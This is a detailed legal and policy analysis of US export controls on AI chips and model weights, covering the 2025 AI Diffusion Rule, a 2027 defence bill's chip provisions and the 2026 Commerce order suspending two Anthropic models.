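Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting" them, and he denied giving the Megaspeed executive confidential information. His statement about what Nvidia believed would not settle a legal case, because BIS's definition of knowledge is broader than belief. Investigators will also ask what warning signs Nvidia saw.

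Senators of both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, complained of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren also wanted to know why the government had let Huang do it. The committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

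IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Banks told a defence conference the hearing had "made the case" for passing the bills at once. The hearing did make the case for the Chip Security Act, but less so for the Overwatch Act, because that bill restricts sales that BIS approves, whereas smuggling was already illegal. Banks also overstated the polling when he claimed that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. In the survey he cited, 57 per cent supported strict limits on those sales and 36 per cent opposed such limits. The higher figure, 64 per cent, came from a question about whether chip policy should put security ahead of sales.

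### The negotiated defence bill

Scott agreed to the three bills on the day of the hearing, giving the negotiators the last approval they needed. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text of more than 4,000 pages, which combines their committee's bill with the one the House passed in July. Neither chamber had voted on it at that point, but the House could do so within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). If enacted, the text will become the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

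The negotiated text weakens the Overwatch Act's ban on the best chips by guaranteeing it for only 18 months, whereas the Senate bill of April had no end date. In WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), Banks describes the ban as putting the President's own policy into law. BIS was already refusing to license Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would change little for exporters. It would affect the President more, because he could no longer offer those chips to Beijing in trade talks, a possibility Senate Democrats had raised when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

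For less advanced chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that each licence would not reduce American supply, take up factory capacity, break existing rules on who can use the chips and for what, or help unauthorised parties to use them remotely. Banks's summary does not mention the certificate about America's lead in total computing power. If that certificate is not required, BIS could realistically approve some sales. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal.

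Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also require the department to impose a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips, which the Remote Access Security Act would only have allowed. A statutory duty would make it harder for a later administration to withdraw the November rule. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the duty extends to data centres inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

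The export measures that Banks and Reuters describe cover chips, access to chips and the machines that make them. Neither account mentions controls on exporting AI models or their weights.

### Why chip bills went further than model bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3, almost the same margin as for the Chip Security Act, so committee votes do not explain the difference. It arose afterwards, when the bills needed floor time or a place in the defence bill.

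The law explains part of this. A chip is a physical product, so a limit on selling it raises no serious question under the First Amendment or the exemption for informational materials. Congress can also define the chips it wants to control with a few numbers that any manufacturer can check, whereas the ENFORCE Act had to rely on phrases such as "serious risk". The civil-liberties groups that opposed that act had no comparable reason to oppose a limit on Blackwell sales. Because nobody doubted BIS's power over chips, Congress could tell BIS how to use that power without first having to establish it.

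The law did not change between December 2025, when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, and a year later, when they accepted the Overwatch Act, but the politics did. Democrats could attack the H200 rule as President Trump's decision, while Banks could still tell Republicans that his bill supported the President. Huang's troubles weakened the bills' best-known opponent. The White House denied being lax and claimed to have "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", which made it awkward for the administration to oppose a bill that wrote part of that regime into law.

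Controls on chips and controls on models also affect different commercial interests. Limits on chip exports hurt Nvidia and AMD but may help American AI laboratories, whose Chinese rivals need the hardware. Most large AI companies still lobbied against the chip bills, though Anthropic did not. Controls on models would restrict what the laboratories can sell and affect the many businesses and researchers who build on open-weight models.

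Finally, the chip measures had come to resemble what the administration and Nvidia were already doing. BIS was refusing licences to export Blackwell chips and had issued its own rule on rented chips, and Nvidia had begun to require tracking software. By contrast, a bill to control exports of model weights would have meant restoring a control that the administration had just repealed.

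## The 2025 rule on model weights, and the exclusion for published software

On 13 January 2025, ten days after the ENFORCE Act lapsed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, as part of a much larger rule on chips. BIS never enforced this control and repealed it in November 2026. The control is the best evidence on whether BIS needed the ENFORCE Act, because the bureau issued it under powers it already had from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). But it did not cover published weights, so it left open the harder question of whether the government can require a licence to publish a model.

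### An earlier control on satellite-image software

BIS had put AI software on the list before. In January 2020 it began to require a licence to export a narrow kind of program that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. Only exports to Canada were exempt. The control covered only programs that let users mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, through a graphical interface, adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and used the trained network to find the object in other images. A program that did all of this but took typed commands instead of using a graphical interface was not covered.

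BIS used 0D521, a temporary category for software that it thinks it should control but that no other entry covers. Entries there expire after a year unless BIS extends them. The control applied to the program that does the training, which is plainly software, so BIS did not have to decide what kind of item a file of weights is.

Cremean groups this control with the 2025 control and describes both as aimed at niche, closed-weight AI. The earlier control had little commercial effect, but it matters legally because BIS had already used ECRA to require licences for one kind of AI software before the sponsors of the ENFORCE Act said in 2024 that BIS lacked clear authority over AI systems.

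### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2025 rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it was about chips. BIS would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, would have faced few limits. Licence applications for China and the other countries in Group D:5 would have faced a presumption of denial.

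The rule would have capped the computing power of the chips that most other countries could receive. According to the text reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the cap for each country was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave it security assurances. Data-centre companies that met strict conditions could apply for separate allowances.

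A smaller part of the rule controlled model weights. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Unlike the ENFORCE Act's definition, it did not depend on what a model could do, so a developer could tell from its own records whether it needed a licence.

### Counting training operations

The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

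Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is 38 per cent of the threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The entry would not have covered Llama even then, because Meta had published the weights. A private model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 and would have needed a licence.

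### Why a compute threshold ages

Few if any models had reached 10^26 operations when BIS issued the rule. A fixed threshold covers more models over time, because companies spend more on training and chips become cheaper. Developers also learn to get better results from less computing power, so dangerous capabilities can appear in models below the threshold.

DeepSeek's V3 is an example of the second problem. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of Llama's total, about a thirtieth of the rule's threshold, and also well below the threshold in Romney's bill. An American company that kept a model like V3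 private could have sold the weights in Shanghai without needing a licence under 4E091.

BIS tried to deal with the first problem by letting the threshold rise. Under a note to the entry, a model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, that number became the new threshold. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt. The idea was sensible, since there is little point in requiring a license to export a private model when foreigners can download an equally good one.

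But BIS measured this in operations as well, which could have defeated the purpose. Suppose a company had trained a private model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and another developer then published an equally capable model trained with a tenth as many. If "needed" referred to the operations the second developer had used, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 and the private model would still have required a licence. If it referred to the operations the first company would have needed using its own methods, the threshold might have risen enough to exempt the private model. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and BIS withdrew the rule before it had to decide. Comparing the models' capabilities directly would have worked better.

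The gap between open and private models has also stayed small. In July 2026 Lawfare reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. A control on private weights might therefore deny a foreign buyer only a few months' advantage. Those months could matter a good deal to an intelligence agency trying to break into computers before their owners fix a newly discovered flaw, but would matter much less to a bank.

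### Who could have received the weights

BIS required a licence to export the weights to any country, including Canada. It would have presumed that it should refuse applications for buyers with headquarters or a parent company outside the United States and the eighteen favoured countries. Brazilian buyers would have faced the same presumption as Chinese ones. Critics of the ENFORCE Act had worried about controls this broad, which BIS imposed without the Act.

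Companies from the favoured countries could use an exception instead of applying for a licence. A German car maker could have received the weights in Germany or at its office in India, but not in China. The London branch of a Chinese bank could not have used the exception, because eligibility depended on where the parent company had its headquarters.

The car maker would have had to keep the weights in a highly secure facility, with vetted staff and dedicated storage devices. BIS also set rules for any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months. A trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 2,000 gigabytes, and copying them in six months takes only about 127 kilobytes per second, far less than an ordinary home broadband connection can carry. Most useful connections would therefore have fallen under these rules, which would have given users only a narrow, carefully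 reviewed way to send requests to the model.

These conditions addressed theft, which an export licence alone does little to prevent. But they applied only to companies that used the exception or the data-centre programme. A laboratory in California that kept its weights in the United States did not have to follow them.

BIS was more lenient about deemed exports to foreign employees. The rule waived the licence requirement for permanent, regular employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or a favoured country. Leading American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule would have disrupted their work immediately. The waiver meant that BIS relied on the laboratories to stop employees from taking the weights home.

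### Weights trained abroad on American chips

To stop companies from avoiding the control by training models outside the United States, BIS extended it to weights produced abroad using advanced chips or computers subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A French laboratory that trained a large private model on Nvidia chips near Paris would have needed US permission to send the weights to Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model. Under AGORA's text, the control also covered models fine-tuned or compressed abroad, so a company could not avoid it by making small changes to the weights.

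To do this, BIS adapted its rules on foreign products, which cover goods made in factories that use American equipment. It treated the data centre as the factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product. The comparison is reasonable, because the weights could not exist without the chips. But the approach would have given the United States authority over much of the world's most advanced AI, since most large models depend on American chip designs. A foreign company might have argued that ECRA, which covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", does not extend to a file that foreigners created abroad. BIS could have replied that it had long applied the same principle to chips made in Taiwan.

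The rule also required cloud companies that helped a customer from outside the favoured countries to train a covered model to consider the risk that the customer would export the weights without a licence. BIS said that the cloud company might then have "aided and abetted" the violation. This applied to data centres in the United States too, so it partly covered a gap that BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access leaves open. A Shanghai laboratory could have rented chips in Virginia, but it would have needed a licence to take the weights home if the model was above the threshold.

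The threshold of 10^26 operations limited how useful this was. At 40 per cent efficiency, 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months to reach it, so a customer that rented that many for a few months could have trained a capable model below the threshold and downloaded it freely.

### What counts as published

BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Posting an American program online would therefore raise licensing questions if the EAR did not exclude most published material.

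The exclusion is in section 734.7 of the EAR. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through a library, a conference open to the public, a subscription that anyone can buy, or a public website, and the publisher may charge for it. A company therefore publishes its model's weights when it posts them for anyone to download and share. Offering the model as a chatbot does not publish the weights, because users don't receive the file.

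The section also covers some unpublished material. For example, researchers may send a dataset or manuscript to foreign co-authors and reviewers if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it. This would probably protect a Berkeley researcher who emails weights to a co-author in Beijing before they release the weights with a paper. It would help less if they planned to publish the paper but keep the weights private.

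Licence conditions on use create more doubt. Civil-liberties groups warned during the debate on the ENFORCE Act that many models described as open might not qualify. The section refers to restrictions on dissemination, however, so a ban on using a model to make weapons should not by itself affect whether the model qualifies if people may pass it on, whereas a term that allows only approved researchers to receive copies would. Many licences fall between these cases, because they allow redistribution only if the next user accepts the same terms. Brief guidance from BIS could settle whether models under these licences qualify.

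The 2025 rule was lenient toward open models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the new control as covering "closed-weight" models, and the rule's conditions for data centres ended with a statement that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The word "intentional" suggests that BIS did not want this statement to cover leaks and thefts. But section 734.7 defines "published" by whether the public can get the material, and it is unclear whether a private model would count as published if a thief posted it.

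### Why a licence cannot recall a file

A company can quickly lose control of model weights, as Meta did with the first version of Llama. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

A licence requirement would have had the same problem. BIS can refuse permission for the next export and punish an American website that ignores the refusal, but it cannot remove a file from computers in China. In principle, the EAR can cover an American item wherever it goes, so BIS could forbid foreigners to pass the file on, but it would rarely know who had a copy. The holders could also fine-tune the model or combine it with another, and after several changes it might be hard to prove where the weights came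 from.

An export control on open weights would therefore have to apply before release. The government would need to know that a company was about to publish a dangerous model and decide in time whether to stop it. Chip exports, by contrast, are licensed one shipment at a time, so BIS can stop the next shipment if it wrongly approved the first.

### What BIS could change on its own

BIS wrote the exclusion for published material and has already narrowed it twice, for encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR until it meets BIS's conditions, though those conditions are now light.

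BIS could add a third exception to the exclusion, for model weights above some threshold of computing power or capability, without a vote in Congress or public comment. It would also have to put weights back on the control list or impose some other licence requirement on them. The text of both changes might take a few paragraphs.

However, BIS could not remove the legal limits by regulation. A licence requirement for publishing weights might still be an unconstitutional prior restraint, and only Congress could change the exemption for informational materials. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

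The gun-file exception is the closest precedent, but appeals courts have not tested it. Gun files that are ready for a 3D printer also have an obvious and limited function, whereas a large language model can help write a novel or find a flaw in a computer network. A ban on publishing a model would therefore stop far more lawful activity.

### The policy of leaving open models alone

The decision to exclude open weights followed advice from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. In July 2024 NTIA, the agency that had asked for public comments on open models, recommended against restricting them at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It wanted the government to study how much risk open models added compared with private models and other existing technology, and to build its own expertise so it could act later if necessary.

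This was a reasonable position in 2024, when the best open models could give only limited help with a serious attack. But it depended on the government noticing a change before a dangerous model came out. Monitoring after publication can show that a restriction should have been in place, but by then it is too late to restrict that model.

The Trump administration supported open models more actively. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release them, partly so that other countries would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary system for reviewing advanced AI, but it did not plan to publish the system. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the system apparently leaves out open-weight models and suggested that the administration wanted the United States to produce more of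 them.

Open models had by then become much more capable. Lawfare warned that they might soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's leading models had recently carried out in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An American export control would not stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model if the company had trained it on its own hardware. Even the 2025 rule, which covered some models trained abroad on American chips, would have exempted the model once the company published its weights.

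Industry groups want to keep the present policy. In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published, supporters of open models argue that attackers can breach closed models too, that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and that more researchers can find and repair weaknesses when the weights are public. These are good reasons to want some open models. But a company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, whereas people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the old version. Openness also does more to help defenders fix flaws in a model than to help them stop attackers who use its abilities.

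On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower AI costs across many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A licence requirement for posting weights online would also keep the weights from Americans, so a broad control would take these savings from ordinary businesses, even those with no foreign customers.

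### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Some lawyers expected it to survive the change of president. That January, Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials, and advised them to prepare. But industry and allied governments protested against the chip limits, according to Morrison Foerster. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

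The department did not formally repeal the rule at that point, so 4E091 remained on the control list. One version of its announcement said that it had "announced" the repeal, and the other said that it had "initiated" the repeal. For the next eighteen months, a company that sold covered weights in Shanghai without a licence would have broken a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce. A later administration could in theory have pursued the company, but reliance on the promise would have been a strong defence.

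In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, whether the department should have submitted its announcement to Congress. The department replied that it had only begun to repeal the rule and explained how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted that the planned repeal was not final, but found that the promise not to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn new rules by a special procedure. The decision came a year after the announcement and did not oblige BIS to enforce the control.

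To finish the repeal, BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, without replacing it. The rule that removed it also restricted the renting of chips and kept a few parts of the 2025 rule, including an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of BIS's control on foreign-made chips.

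### Whether BIS needed the ENFORCE Act

BIS wrote this detailed control without a new statute, citing its usual authorities, ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Commerce Department dropped the rule because it considered the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and gave no sign that it doubted its legal power to issue the rule.

This strongly supports the view that the law already allowed BIS to control private sales of weights, but does not prove it, because a court can strike down an agency's rule. The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it harder for agencies to rely on their own reading of an unclear statute. A judge would have decided independently whether weights are "technology", although ECRA's broad wording would have given BIS a good argument.

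No court ruled on whether the rule was lawful. BIS abandoned it before companies had to comply, so few had a reason to sue, and ECRA would have blocked many of the usual grounds for a challenge. Developers who publish their weights were the most obvious plaintiffs for a free-speech claim, but they were exempt. A private laboratory could have raised the exemption for informational materials, and a foreign one could have disputed the rule on models trained abroad, but either would have needed an actual dispute over a licence or a penalty.

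The rule would not have tested BIS's power over online access either. Under its conditions, data centres could let customers use models over the internet, and this would be forbidden only if the government imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. A user in Shanghai could therefore have kept using a model online even if BIS would not have let her download its weights.

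## The 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and whether access is an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against a finished AI model for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, a leading American AI company, requiring a licence before any foreigner could have its two newest models. The department did not revive its rule on model weights, which it was still declining to enforce. Almost all foreign users reached the models over the internet, so the letter could have much effect only if using a model counts as exporting it. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

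### From the first letter to the last

In April, Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions because it considered a wider release too risky, given how good the model was at finding security flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. It planned to offer invited organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without some of those safeguards (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Within days of Fable 5's release, officials learned of a reported way to get round its safeguards.

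Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required the company to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger. The term "foreign person" covers foreign companies and individuals, including Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

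The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The approved list contained more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) noted that Lutnick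 kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the is-informed clause in section 744.22 of the EAR, the provision on military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other named countries. The clause also covers unlisted items, so it could apply even though BIS was not enforcing its entry for model weights.

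The order covered far more than those countries. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a nurse in Toronto who used Fable 5 to draft letters. The best defence of this breadth is that the clause also covers the risk that someone will divert an item to those countries' intelligence services. Chinese intelligence officers are unlikely to open an account from Beijing in their own names, and could easily avoid a rule limited to a few countries by using a front company in Singapore. Mayer Brown, a law firm, also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

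But a spy can use an American front company too, and the order left Americans free to use both models. The clause also covers only "specific" exports and transfers, and an order covering every transfer to every foreigner does not seem specific. BIS had usually sent such letters to stop sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

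Semafor reported that officials were worried about one partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because of its links to China. A letter naming that company would have fitted the clause much better. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

The second ground was ECRA's section on emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce put interim controls on technologies that are essential to national security. The section expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress expected letters of this general kind. It is also not limited to a few countries, which makes it a better basis for a worldwide order than the provision on military intelligence.

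The section on emerging technologies has a procedural weakness as a basis for the order. Its interim controls are for technologies that the government has identified through ECRA's process of interagency review and public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That is a good answer for a letter about military intelligence, but it does not explain how Commerce could use the section on emerging technologies without the process that the section requires. Commerce had asked for public comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, but a request for comments is not a decision to control something, and it came long before models with these abilities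 existed.

The section also forbids controls on anything IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects. Both grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers, so Commerce still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

### The weights

Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which appeared three days after the order and one day before Bloomberg published the letter. He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

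The weights fit export control law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. BIS's 2025 rule had avoided this by waiving the licence requirement for most such employees. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees only after two weeks, and only for Mythos 5.

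The letter's wording allows this narrow reading. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter covered sending the "model" abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person. None of these obviously includes answering a customer's question. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbots at all.

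If he was right, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers. Few companies would have taken that risk with less than ninety minutes to comply and criminal penalties if they guessed wrong. Lutnick's second letter also makes it fairly clear that he meant to cover use. It permitted trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees, who would have needed an exemption to log in only if logging in was an export.

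### The model's answers

Alternatively, Anthropic may have exported the models' answers, some of which might count as technology. The EAR controls some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so if a user in Moscow gets instructions from the model for building such a tool, Anthropic has arguably sent controlled technology to Russia. This theory avoids the argument about what counts as a release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

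However, it would not cover the nurse's letters. Lutnick also applied the licence requirement to the models, not to particular answers, and he did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein saw this as the main factual dispute between the two sides. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order also objects on legal grounds that an answer nobody has requested does not exist yet, so the user has at most potential access to it, which BIS does not treat as a release.

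### Access itself

Only the third theory, that access is a release of the model, is as broad as the order. The Harvard essay argues against it mainly by comparing a hosted model with object code, which BIS's rule on deemed exports does not cover even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If a company can give a foreign engineer in Seattle a complete program in object code because she cannot read it, it should also be able to let her send questions to a program that stays on its own servers.

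The comparison is weaker for users abroad. The exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports, so a company that emails the same program to Mumbai has still exported it. For a customer in Mumbai who uses Fable 5 online, the better argument is that the model never left the United States. BIS had taken that view of cloud services since 2009.

The essay expects Commerce to cite the risk of distillation in reply. A rival laboratory that trains its own model on enough of another model's answers may eventually gain much of what makes the weights valuable. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted abilities from its models in this way. The essay answers that object code can also be reverse engineered, but BIS does not treat handing it over as a release.

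That answer needs some qualification, because distillation may be a far more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to recover source code. But a release has to reveal the technology itself, and distillation produces new weights that behave somewhat like the original ones, which the rival still has not seen. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk would justify limits on heavy use by competitors much more easily than a ban on the nurse.

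The Harvard essay makes the stronger argument about access. Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He found the framework plausible because the government could rely on the model's weights or its answers, but neither theory supports an order as broad as the one Lutnick issued.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took the House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 as a sign that BIS did not already have power over remote access. Otherwise, the House would have had little reason to pass a bill granting it.

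The government could reply that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt. The bill might only confirm a power BIS already had, much as the ENFORCE Act would have done for private sales of weights. A House vote in 2026 also cannot settle what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018, and the Senate had not passed the bill. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), the Supreme Court warned that a proposal that never became law is an especially risky guide to the meaning of an earlier statute. A court would probably give the inference little weight by itself.

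BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. The Harvard essay suggests that Congress accepted BIS's idea of a deemed export by leaving it in place. By the same reasoning, Congress also accepted BIS's view that cloud computing is a service, because BIS had published its opinions on this before Congress passed ECRA. BIS's interim final rule on rented chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, supports the same conclusion, because it requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre but not to log in to them. BIS would hardly have needed this indirect method if logging in were already an export.

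The Remote Access Security Act would have filled this gap, but only after BIS had found a serious risk and written regulations. The ENFORCE Act would have suited the case better. Its licensing power covered services relating to a dangerous model, so Commerce would not have had to show that Anthropic had exported anything.

Commerce could have used its existing controls on US persons in the same way, but only to stop Anthropic from serving bodies such as Chinese or Russian military intelligence. That order would have been much narrower, and Anthropic would still have had to identify which of its customers worked for those bodies.

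### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion, based in San Jose, uses Anthropic's models in its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada, so the order covered them even on a narrow reading of who was foreign. It filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the order aside and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors.

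MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The last claim faced a problem because ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from that Act's provisions on judicial review. A judge therefore could not ask the usual questions, such as whether the department had considered the evidence or explained its reasoning.

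Despite the exemption, a challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that it is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the agency's legal powers. To succeed on an *ultra vires* claim, the challenger must show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit, not just that it misread a statute. Courts rarely find such a violation.

FedEx argued in a lawsuit that the EAR exposed it to penalties for shipments whose contents it could not realistically check, a complaint rather like Anthropic's about its users' nationality. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al*, in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022. The same year, a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow Commerce to blacklist companies for human rights abuses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C.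 Circuit that the company was unlikely to win, and the court refused to suspend the listing.

Legion's argument that access is not an export might have failed under this test even if it was correct, because ECRA defines an export but does not specifically forbid Commerce to treat a log-in as one. Legion also relied on the exemption for informational materials. That claim fit the test better, because Congress expressly told Commerce not to control exempt material, although it is uncertain whether a model or its answers qualify. A challenger could have made a similar argument about the public process for identifying emerging technologies, which is also mandatory.

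Anthropic might have had a constitutional claim, which would have avoided ECRA's limits. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling did not concern Lutnick's order. To win a similar case over that order, Anthropic would have needed evidence that Lutnick was also punishing it for its criticism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order, but Lutnick lifted it within three weeks, which suggests he was not trying to ruin the company.

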